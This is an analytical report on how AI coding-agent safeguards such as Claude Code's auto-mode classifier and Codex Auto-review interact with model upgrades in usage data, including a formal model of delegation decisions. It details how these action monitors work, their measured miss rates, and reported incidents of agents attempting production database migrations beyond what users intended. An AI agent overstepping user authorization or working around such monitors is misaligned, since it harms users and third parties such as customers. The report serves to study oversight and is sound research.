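# Separating the effect of safeguards from the effect of better models in AI agent usage data

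## Why safeguards and better models arrive together

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and operating other software, with little instruction from the user in between. Companies that sell agents record how people use them, and researchers study those records for signs that users are handing over riskier work. A rise in such work may come from better models or from new safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent's actions. Companies often add safeguards within weeks of releasing a more capable model. A user who gives an agent access to a live system in September, but would not have in June, may be responding to the new model, the new safeguard, or a mistaken idea of what the safeguard does.

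### One task and the records it leaves

A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a website that cuts off long foreign phone numbers. The agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions and instructions. When the model's output requests a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a harness of this kind for Claude models.

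The agent searches the code and finds that the database allows only fifteen characters for a phone number. It edits the page that accepts the numbers, writes a migration (a script that changes the structure of a database) and runs the tests on a copy. Then it applies the migration to the production database, the live one that holds the shop's customers and orders. Undoing a mistake in the code takes a few minutes, because version control keeps the old files. But a mistake in applying the migration can corrupt customer records or take the shop offline, and restoring a backup loses every order placed since it was made.

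Consequential delegation means handing an agent a task in which a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse. The phone-number task is consequential because of its last step. If the developer had asked only for the script, and had checked and run it herself, she would have delegated ordinary coding work. This danger has arisen in practice. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's internal incident log includes attempted migrations against a production database, in which the model went beyond what the user intended.

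The simplest safeguard against this is the permission prompt, where the harness stops before an action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's Manual mode, which lets the agent read files without approval but requires it for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Our developer would see separate prompts for the edit, the tests and the migration, all in much the same form.

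Telemetry is the usage data that a product collects automatically. For this task it might include the model version, the permission mode, each command and the answer to each prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) lists what OpenAI monitors for a comparable safeguard in Codex, its coding agent: how often actions need review, how often the reviewer approves or rejects them, how much delay this adds, how often users override a verdict, and which commands the reviewer flags most. These measures describe how the safeguard operates, but they do not record why the developer let the agent access the database, or whether she would have done so without the safeguard.

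### How auto mode replaces the prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions before they run, instead of the user. The classifier is a separate language model from the one doing the work. The harness first applies the user's own rules, such as one that always allows the test command. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with a few exceptions. Everything else, including the migration, goes to the classifier, whose default list of actions to block includes production migrations.

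The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple look-ups. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification could not influence the classifier's decision, and left out the output of the agent's commands because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. A fast first pass produces a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, which reasons at length before deciding.

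In Anthropic's own tests, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls from the company's staff, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full process also let through about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, which is a small sample. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorized the action. A request to fix phone numbers could lead to this error because it neither mentions the production database nor rules it out.

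When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the waiting action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

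Anthropic warns in its documentation against relying on auto mode as a full substitute for human review of sensitive operations, and it still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. His riskiest work therefore appears in telemetry under a different mode, and a count of auto mode sessions would miss it.

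### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. The best-known argument about it comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). American rules of the 1960s required seat belts, padded dashboards and similar devices in new cars, and engineering studies implied that these would save many lives. Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so they drive faster when a device makes crashes less deadly. He concluded from accident records that riskier driving had cancelled almost all of the benefit, because the rules saved some lives inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

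Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Robert Crandall and John Graham, 1984) found signs of riskier driving but a net saving of lives. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) studied American seat belt laws and found fewer deaths among people in cars and no significant increase among people outside them. Assuming that riskier behavior fully cancels a safeguard's benefit is therefore a poor default, for AI agents as well as cars.

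Peltzman's drivers reasonably accepted some extra risk in return for something they valued, and a developer who delegates a migration because a good classifier is in place may be doing the same. But if a safeguard stops half of all harmful mistakes and users hand over twice as many tasks of the same risk, the number of harmful mistakes stays the same. Some of that harm falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as the shop's customers.

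### A calendar of paired releases

The main example is the arrival of auto mode and the model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the safeguard in March 2026 (on 24 March, according to the Gaugr blog) as a research preview, an early opt-in version. It worked at first with two existing models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. Two weeks later, on 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It stayed optional for enterprise customers and API users for the time being.

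| Date | Model | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 becomes the default in Claude Code | Checkpoints in Claude Code |
| 29 October 2025 | Composer, Cursor's first agentic coding model | Sandboxed terminals by default on macOS |
| March 2026 | No paired release; works with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Auto mode as a research preview |
| Week of 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review in Codex |
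| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | |
| 7 August 2026 | | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default |
| 14 August 2026 | | Auto mode applies to new sessions on Pro, Max and Team |

Anthropic itself linked the two releases. The August announcement describes Opus 5, with auto mode on, as "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also announced the model as the default on the Max plan. A Max subscriber who had never changed a setting could therefore receive a new model and a new form of review within three weeks. Her usage data would change even if her intentions stayed the same, because commands that used to wait for her approval now run once the classifier passes them.

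In Anthropic's own tests, the new model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench. Anthropic also called it the safest of its models at avoiding reckless actions with hard-to-reverse side effects. In a comment that Anthropic chose to publish, one early customer praised the kind of judgment "that lets us trust it with less oversight". People can therefore delegate consequential work to a better model because it is more capable or more careful, even without a separate safeguard.

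Earlier releases follow a similar pattern. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Nolan, 2025) reported the model's launch on 29 September 2025. On the same day, *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced checkpoints, which save the state of the code before each change and let the user rewind. Anthropic presented them as a way to take on more ambitious tasks, knowing that it was always possible to return to an earlier state. But checkpoints cover only the agent's own edits to files. Anthropic states that they do not apply to shell commands, so a rewind would restore the developer's code but not the altered database. A user who missed this limit could wrongly feel protected when the agent runs shell commands.

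Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, released version 2.0 on 29 October 2025 (Willison, *Composer*, 2025). Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* lists both the Composer model and sandboxed terminals in that release. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, and Cursor's let commands read and write the user's workspace but blocked internet access. Sandboxing was in beta in the previous version and became the default on macOS in 2.0. Version 2.0 also improved the harness for all models, which Cursor credited with a notable gain in quality. Users who kept their old model therefore also got a better agent, which a comparison by model name alone would not show.

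OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April as a mode that lets Codex work longer with fewer approvals. Latent Space's *GPT 5.5 and OpenAI Codex Superapp* reported it among the Codex upgrades that shipped alongside the model GPT-5.5. Auto-review combines a sandbox with a second agent that judges any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. The second agent ran on an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

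### Why developers release them together

Permission prompts suit short tasks, when the user is watching the screen and can answer every few minutes. If the user has gone home, the agent waits. A model that can work for six hours is therefore little more useful than one that can work for ten minutes if both must stop at the same prompt. One reason Anthropic gave for auto mode was that users could not start a large task and walk away under the old default. Vorwerck adds that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Cursor reported a related problem, with code review and testing becoming the new bottlenecks as its staff used agents more.

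Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with numbers from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 would cross its boundary. With manual approval, each of the 720 interrupts the user. With Auto-review, the second agent approves 713 and rejects seven, and Codex finds a safer route in four of those seven cases, leaving three interruptions. The ratio will vary with the work and the settings, but a drop this large changes which tasks a user can sensibly delegate. Some of the extra delegation after such a release may come from convenience rather than from a change in how safe users think the agent is.

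Longer work also wears down the old safeguard. Anthropic reported in its account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August announcement put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the announcement also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". (Both companies sell the agents in question and have an interest in showing that prompts work badly.)

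Auto mode therefore adds protection for users who had been skipping all checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for those who read every prompt carefully. Risk compensation would lead the first group to delegate more and the second to delegate less, and an average over both groups could hide these changes.

Safeguards and better models also arrive together for technical reasons. Auto mode does not run on older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a user who wants the safeguard has to use a newer model. The classifier also improves along with the models. It first ran on Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as its default. The rules have changed between versions of Claude Code, mostly toward blocking more, though the classifier now allows routine pushes of code to a project's main branch that it once blocked. As a result, "auto mode" refers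 to a slightly different safeguard in a record from April than in one from September.

None of this proves that Anthropic timed the August change to suit Opus 5. The company had been testing auto mode for several months, and the tests may have finished then. Changes in usage can also lead to a new safeguard, as when users take on longer tasks and tire of the prompts, and the developer builds something to replace them. Whatever the reason for the overlap in dates, it makes the safeguard's effect hard to separate from the model's in the telemetry.

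If agents made twice as many changes to production databases in September 2026 as in June, part of the rise could be a capability effect, the change in delegation that a better model causes with the safeguard held fixed. Part could also be a safeguard effect, the change that a safeguard causes with the model held fixed. Some of the safeguard effect could be misplaced trust, meaning delegation that users would not choose if they knew the agent's true error rate and the safeguard's true catch rate. The total rise would not be enough to determine how much each contributed, so separating them would require further evidence.

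## What has to be separated: a simple model of the decision to delegate

A developer who delegates a production migration to an agent accepts some chance of a serious mistake in return for not having to do the work herself. A short formula can illustrate this tradeoff. Its numbers are invented except where they come from a named test.

### The largest loss a user will accept

Let p be the chance that the agent does the task correctly, and B the benefit to the user when it does. Let L be the loss from an error that nothing stops, and g the share of errors that the safeguard catches in time. Assume the user neither gains nor loses when the safeguard catches an error.

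The expected benefit of delegating is then pB. A loss occurs only if the agent makes an error, which has probability 1 − p, and the safeguard misses it, which has probability 1 − g. The user therefore delegates when

pB > (1 − p)(1 − g)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − g) gives the largest loss she will accept:

L* = pB / ((1 − p)(1 − g))

If we set B to 1, losses are measured in multiples of the benefit. If the phone-number task saves the developer an hour, a loss of 18 means damage worth 18 hours of her work. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the safeguard catches half of its errors. Then one delegation in twenty ends in harm, and L* is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. She would delegate a migration if its failure could do 15 hours' worth of damage, but would do it herself if the damage could reach 30 hours.

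| Largest acceptable loss, with B = 1 | Safeguard catches 50% | Safeguard catches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 18 | 36 |
| Agent succeeds 95% of the time | 38 | 76 |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, and raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% halves the number of errors that get through, so the two improvements have almost the same effect on L*. The limit is slightly higher with the better model (38 against 36) because it also completes more tasks.

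Taking logarithms separates the two causes:

ln L* = ln B + ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(1 / (1 − g))

The second term on the right depends only on the agent's success rate, and the third only on the safeguard. In this example, the better model adds 0.75 to the logarithm and the better safeguard adds 0.69. Telemetry contains neither term and at most shows which tasks the developer delegated. If the largest possible loss among those tasks rises from about 18 to about 37, either improvement could explain the change.

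### When trust is misplaced

Users act on what they believe about p and g, but the harm depends on the true values. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the safeguard catches 75% of errors, but the developer believes it catches 90%. She will accept losses of up to 90, although the true break-even point is 36.

If a task has a possible loss of 60, she expects to lose 0.6 on average and gain 0.9, so she delegates it. Her true expected loss is 0.10 × 0.25 × 60 = 1.5, which is more than the gain. She would have kept the task if she had known the true catch rate, so her trust is misplaced. In general, trust is misplaced when the possible loss is above the limit implied by the true rates but below the limit implied by the user's beliefs.

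The same false belief does not lead to a wrong decision on a task with a possible loss of 20, because delegating it is worthwhile at either catch rate. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that trust was misplaced, since at these true rates one delegation in forty ends in harm even when the user's beliefs are all correct.

A safeguard effect can therefore be partly justified and partly misplaced. Without a safeguard, the developer's limit would be a loss of 9. If she delegates tasks with losses of up to 90 once the safeguard is added, the whole increase is a safeguard effect, but only the tasks above 36 involve misplaced trust. Delegating those between 9 and 36 is a sensible response to real protection, like the one Peltzman attributed to drivers. Usage data would show both as a single increase.

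Research on consumer products has found both kinds of response. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) studied how 200 people responded to cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. Participants believed these lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the difference. The study estimated that the feature would prevent many more injuries than any loss of care would cause.

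In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi found no downward shift in poisoning rates for medicines and other household products with safety caps, which he attributed partly to parents leaving the bottles open. Poisonings from related products without caps rose. He called this a lulling effect, and he listed misperception of the caps' benefit as a separate problem from reduced care. He acknowledged that he could not separate the regulation's exact contribution from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

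A capability effect can rest on a mistake too. If the true success rate is 90% but the developer believes it is 95%, she will accept losses of up to 76 with the 75% safeguard, although the break-even point is still 36. She would reach the same limit if she judged the agent correctly but believed that the safeguard catches 88%. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A user who puts both rates at 85% underrates the agent and overrates the safeguard, but her limit is about 38, so she makes nearly the right decisions.

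Users could easily be wrong about g, because a safeguard has no single catch rate. Anthropic reported two rates from a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The table below also includes the test on dangerous actions from real sessions and Anthropic's test on synthetic attempts to leak data. Putting these rates into the formula, with a success rate of 90% and a benefit of 1, gives very different limits.

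| Reviewer and test | Share caught | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, staged dangerous commands | 13.6% | 10 |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 89% | 82 |
| Auto mode, 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | 83% | 53 |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | 158 |

For the developer's migration, the 83% rate is probably the most relevant, because those actions came from agents that overstepped while trying to help. If she relied on the 94.3% rate instead, she would accept three times the loss. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so their low rate may understate how carefully people review commands on their own systems. A developer who reads every prompt and catches 95% of errors has a limit of 180, higher than any in the table. Anthropic, which sells the product, published these catch rates without any measure of what users believe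 they are.

Misplaced trust also differs from delegation that harms someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to use an AI system and how carefully to check its output. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure lowers their payoffs by 6 and 12. If the effort of doing a task herself lowers the worker's payoff by 2 and the employer's by 30% of that, delegating without checks raises her payoff from 2.5 to 3.1 and lowers the employer's from 6.9 to 4.9. She knows all the rates, so her trust is not misplaced, but the employer still has reason to object.

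### What the model leaves out

**Supervision costs.** The formula treats supervision as free. If answering prompts and checking results costs the user c, she delegates only when pB − c exceeds the expected loss, and her limit becomes

L* = (pB − c) / ((1 − p)(1 − g))

With a success rate of 90%, a catch rate of 50% and a supervision cost of 0.3, the limit is 12. Removing the supervision cost raises the limit to 18, even though the agent makes as many errors as before and the safeguard catches no more of them. If a new safeguard lowers the supervision cost, the resulting increase is part of the safeguard effect, even though it comes from convenience.

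Users also choose how much to supervise. In the model by Huang and colleagues, more effort catches more errors, but each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors and is more burdensome. The worker's best choice is always one of three options: doing the task herself, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. A small change in the AI's quality or her own skill can move her abruptly from one option to another, so a sudden jump in one user's delegation doesn't necessarily have a large cause. When the researchers added a penalty that grows with the amount of delegation, the change became more gradual.

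They also applied the model to a radiology dataset. One clinician matched the experts' labels in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case. The researchers inferred from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate is very uncertain because the clinician with AI matched the experts in only one more case than the AI alone. The researchers present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

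Many users act out of habit instead of weighing each task afresh. In the study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may therefore decide whether to delegate when they read the plan, and their answers to later prompts may be weak evidence of that decision.

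A user may also fail to notice a safeguard, or keep her old habits after it arrives. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a review by Hedlund which found that risk compensation occurs in some settings but not others, depending partly on how visible the safety measure was and how much effect people thought it had. In the formula, a safeguard that nobody notices reduces harm but does not change L*.

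**Cautious users.** The formula assumes that users act on their best estimate of each rate, but many people are more cautious. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who delegate only when they are highly confident that it is safe, because one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. If a developer thinks the safeguard catches between 50% and 90% of errors and acts on the lower figure, her limit is 18 at a success rate of 90%. If a few months of experience narrow the range to between 70% and 90%, her limit rises to 30, although neither the agent nor the safeguard has changed. Users also learn only from the tasks they delegate, so someone who never delegates a migration gets no evidence about migrations.

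### Four combinations of model and safeguard

Even if users do not follow the formula, a researcher can compare their behavior under different conditions. Suppose similar groups of users each had a different combination of AI model and safeguard, and a researcher measured the share of each group's delegated tasks that were consequential. The shares below are invented.

| Share of consequential tasks | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
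|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 15% | 20% |

The safeguard raises the share by 2 percentage points on the old model and by 5 on the new one. The new model raises it by 5 points without the safeguard and by 8 with it. Each improvement has a larger effect when the other is present, which statisticians call an interaction. This is plausible for agents. If the old model rarely finishes a migration, few users will try one even with the safeguard. Once the new model makes the task feasible, the safeguard affects whether they risk it.

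The split of the 10-point rise between the model and the safeguard depends on which we count first. If we count the model first, it accounts for the step from 10% to 15% and the safeguard for the step from 15% to 20%, so each gets 5 points. If we count the safeguard first, it gets 2 points and the model gets 8. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.5 points to the safeguard and 6.5 to the model.

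The model alone adds 5 points and the safeguard alone adds 2. The remaining 3 points appear only when both are present, and the average, by convention, gives half of them to each. In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) argues for reporting such a joint effect separately. She compares it to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of the drink to whichever went into the cup last.

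The choice made a large difference in one of her own results. She studied why the share of couples with equal education had changed in five countries, and separated changes in people's preferences from changes in how many men and women had each level of education. For Romania between 1977 and 2011, the joint effect was about as large as the effect of preferences and had the opposite sign, so preferences had a substantial negative effect when she reported the joint effect separately and almost none when she added the joint effect to them.

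For AI agents, the right figure depends on the question. A company that wants to know what would happen if it removed the safeguard from the new model needs the 5-point effect, and one considering the safeguard for customers on the old model needs the 2-point effect. The 3.5-point average is the wrong figure for both, though it is a reasonable summary when there is no reason to prefer one order over the other. We can't tell from any of these figures how much of the safeguard effect comes from misplaced trust, because the table has no data on what users believed.

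### Why interaction depends on the scale

In the table above, the two improvements together raise the share by more than the sum of their separate effects. They also multiply it by more than the product of their separate effects. The new model alone multiplies the share by 1.5 and the safeguard alone by 1.2, so the product is 1.8, but the two together multiply it by 2.

With slightly different numbers, the interaction would be positive in percentage points but negative in ratios. If the share with both improvements were 17.5%, the rise would be 7.5 points, more than the 7 points that the separate effects add up to. But the share would be only 1.75 times its starting value, less than the 1.8 times that the separate effects multiply to.

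*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from lung cancer research. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than if the separate effects were added, but 0.78 times what it would be if they were multiplied. The paper also notes that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, additive or multiplicative. A claim that a safeguard "interacts" with a better model therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

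The formula for L* has the same property. Starting from a limit of 18, the better model alone adds 20 and the better safeguard alone adds 18, but together they add 58. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up without interaction. Usage data need not follow either pattern, because the share of consequential tasks also depends on how many tasks fall between a user's old limit and her new one.

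VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales but consider differences in risk more relevant to public health because they can be converted into numbers of people. The same reasoning applies to consequential delegation. Out of every 10,000 delegated tasks, the safeguard in the table adds 200 consequential ones on the old model and 500 on the new. Those numbers matter to anyone worried about total harm, but estimating the difference between them precisely takes much more data than estimating either effect alone.

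### What a simultaneous release can reveal

Suppose a company gives all its users the new model and the safeguard on the same day. It sees a share of 10% before the release and 20% afterwards. It never sees the 12% and 15% in the other two cells, because no user has only the new model or only the safeguard.

Let m be the effect of the new model alone, s the effect of the safeguard alone and i the interaction, all in percentage points. The data then give one equation:

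m + s + i = 10

The values in the table satisfy it, with m = 5, s = 2 and i = 3. A rise that comes entirely from the model (m = 10, s = 0, i = 0) or entirely from the safeguard (m = 0, s = 10, i = 0) also satisfies it. The safeguard could even have made users more cautious, with m = 12, s = −2 and i = 0. All of these produce the same records, so nobody can tell them apart by analyzing the records alone.

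A regression cannot solve this problem. To estimate the three effects, an analyst would code the new model and the safeguard as 0 or 1 in each record and use their product for the interaction. All three values are 0 in every record before the release and 1 in every record after it. Because the three columns are identical, the regression can estimate only the sum of their effects. Statistical software typically drops the duplicate columns and assigns all 10 points to the one that remains, which may be the column labeled "new model" only because the analyst entered it first.

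Data from more users would make the estimate of the 10 points more precise but would not help divide them. Controlling for a user's occupation or country does not help either, because the three columns are still identical within each group. The 10 points may also include the effect of another change at the same time, such as a price cut.

An analyst could try to estimate each effect's share with the formula. If tests showed that the success rate had risen from 90% to 95% and the catch rate from 50% to 75%, the better model would account for 52% of the rise in the logarithm of L*. But that figure is valid only if users know both rates and weigh them as the formula does. The usage data would be equally consistent with users who had never heard of the safeguard.

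Researchers who study social policy often face a milder version of this problem, because governments tend to adopt several policies at once. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) examined 13 social policy databases and measured how much of the variation in one policy, across places and dates, the other policies could explain. If a model and a safeguard reach everyone on the same day, each explains all of the variation in the other.

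The rise can be divided between the model and the safeguard only if the two changed at different times for some users. Anthropic's 2026 releases produced a few such users. Some Max subscribers who had not turned on auto mode used Opus 5 with the old prompts for three weeks before the default changed. Others had opted into auto mode months earlier and used it with older models. These early adopters chose the safeguard themselves, so they may differ from other users. Three weeks may also be shorter than the adaptation lag, the time between a model's release and the change in what users ask of it.

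## What published usage data show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have all published studies of how people use their agents. Each found that users were giving agents longer or more ambitious work than a few months earlier. But both models and safeguards changed during the periods studied, and most of the trends have no comparison group. Some of the studies look for clues to the cause in the trends themselves, such as whether usage jumped when a new model came out.

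### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents. The paper's main measure for Claude Code is turn length, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed around 45 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

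The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argued that if autonomy depended only on capability, each launch should have produced a sharp jump. It suggested that other factors also contributed, such as experienced users coming to trust the tool, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It also concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent.

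Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy. A better model may finish the same work faster, and so may subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel. Harder tasks, however, make turns longer. The figures show only the net result of these changes, in a user base that was growing quickly.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Growth alone could explain the drop. If the new users ran as many turns as the existing users but no very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall to the existing users' 99.8th, even though nobody had changed their behavior. Anthropic also suggested that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

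A small number of people may account for many of the longest turns. Cursor reported that over four weeks, the most engaged 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that models read and write. If Claude Code is similar, the near-doubling could reflect a few heavy users who learned to leave long jobs running.

Anthropic also compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic described this as a steady accumulation of trust, but noted that the default setting at the time required approval for each action, so some users may just have been changing it to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and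 stepping in, or their tasks may have been harder.

This comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study came out. Anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. Newer models were also available by their 750th session. The difference between 20% and 40% could come from growing trust, from the kind of person who uses an agent that much, or from better models.

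### Why a capability effect can look smooth

The argument from smoothness assumes that users respond to a better model almost at once. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a slower response. Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago, studied developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Average weekly messages per user rose 44%. Low-complexity messages rose 22% and high-complexity messages rose 68%, so the ratio of high- to low-complexity messages rose about 38%.

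Developers first used the better models to do more of the same kinds of work. They began to request more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. The researchers suggest that developers needed time to discover what the better models could do, and companies needed time to reorganize their work around them.

The lag produces a smooth trend only if it varies between users. If every user waited exactly five weeks, usage would still jump, five weeks after each release. Suppose a company releases a better model every eight weeks, and each one eventually adds ten minutes to the 99.9th percentile. If that gain builds up evenly over the following eight weeks, as users find out at different times what the model can do, the figure rises by 1.25 minutes a week. After sixteen weeks, better models alone have raised it from 25 minutes to 45 in a straight line, with no jump on either release date.

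Whether the rise was smooth is also debatable. Latent Space described the same chart as dipping when the user base doubled, then rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6. A better model that quickly affected usage would produce such a rebound, but a single rebound is weak evidence.

The absence of jumps is as much evidence against an effect from safeguards as against one from better models. Anthropic introduced checkpoints on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, just before the rise it measured. Users need time to notice a safeguard and learn what it covers, so its effect could also build up gradually. A smooth trend does make it unlikely that a model or a safeguard had a large effect that reached most heavy users within days.

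The Cursor study also has problems as evidence for a capability effect. Melas-Kyriazi names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the important model releases of the period, but mentions no group of developers who went without them, or any other method for separating the models' effect from other changes. One such change was Cursor 2.0, which came out during the study with sandboxed terminals and an improved harness. An earlier study that Cursor reported did have a baseline group, and found that developers merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) relative to that group's trend. This comparison removes any change that would have happened anyway, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

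The length of the lag is also uncertain. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, from about mid-February 2026. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had been available since the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 was out by then. Most of the change took longer than six weeks if developers were responding to the older models, but less time if they were responding to Opus 4.6. Four to six weeks is therefore at best a rough estimate of the adaptation lag, and it may not apply to consequential work, where users have more reason to wait.

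Complex tasks are also not necessarily consequential. Changing one line in a payment system can be more dangerous than designing a large prototype. Among types of task, documentation, where mistakes are usually easy to fix, grew most (62%), followed by architecture (52%) and code review (51%), while work on user interfaces grew 15%. However, Melas-Kyriazi suggests that better models may make developers more willing to use agents for tasks that span several systems, such as architecture and deployment, and mistakes in deployment can have serious consequences.

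### More valuable and more ambitious tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and classified the session by its main activity. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, running pipelines, and monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

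Part of the rise in operating software follows from the decline in fixing, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Excluding fixing sessions, operating software rose from about 21% of sessions to 26%. Had it stayed at 21% of that group, it would still have reached 17% of all sessions, so the decline in fixing accounts for about three of the seven percentage points. Better models may have caused that decline if they write code that needs fewer repairs, but this would not mean that anyone had decided to trust an agent with a live system. The operating software category also combines very different risks, since watching a server's logs is far safer than deploying to it.

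The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the same period. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and it cautions that these prices are coarse and mainly useful for comparing tasks. The value rose by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it, so the overall rise was not just a shift toward more expensive kinds of work. But a task's price is a better guide to the benefit from doing it well (B in the delegation formula) than to the loss from getting it wrong (L).

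The study used statistical controls to test whether people who know more about a task get better results from the agent. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users in the same broad type of occupation. A separate regression, on how much Claude does per prompt, also controlled for model family. Comparing sessions within the same month removes changes over time, so these comparisons cannot explain them. But Anthropic presents the trends in operating software and task value without comparable adjustments for new models, new safeguards or new users. The mix of users was also changing, with management, sales and legal occupations growing fastest outside software.

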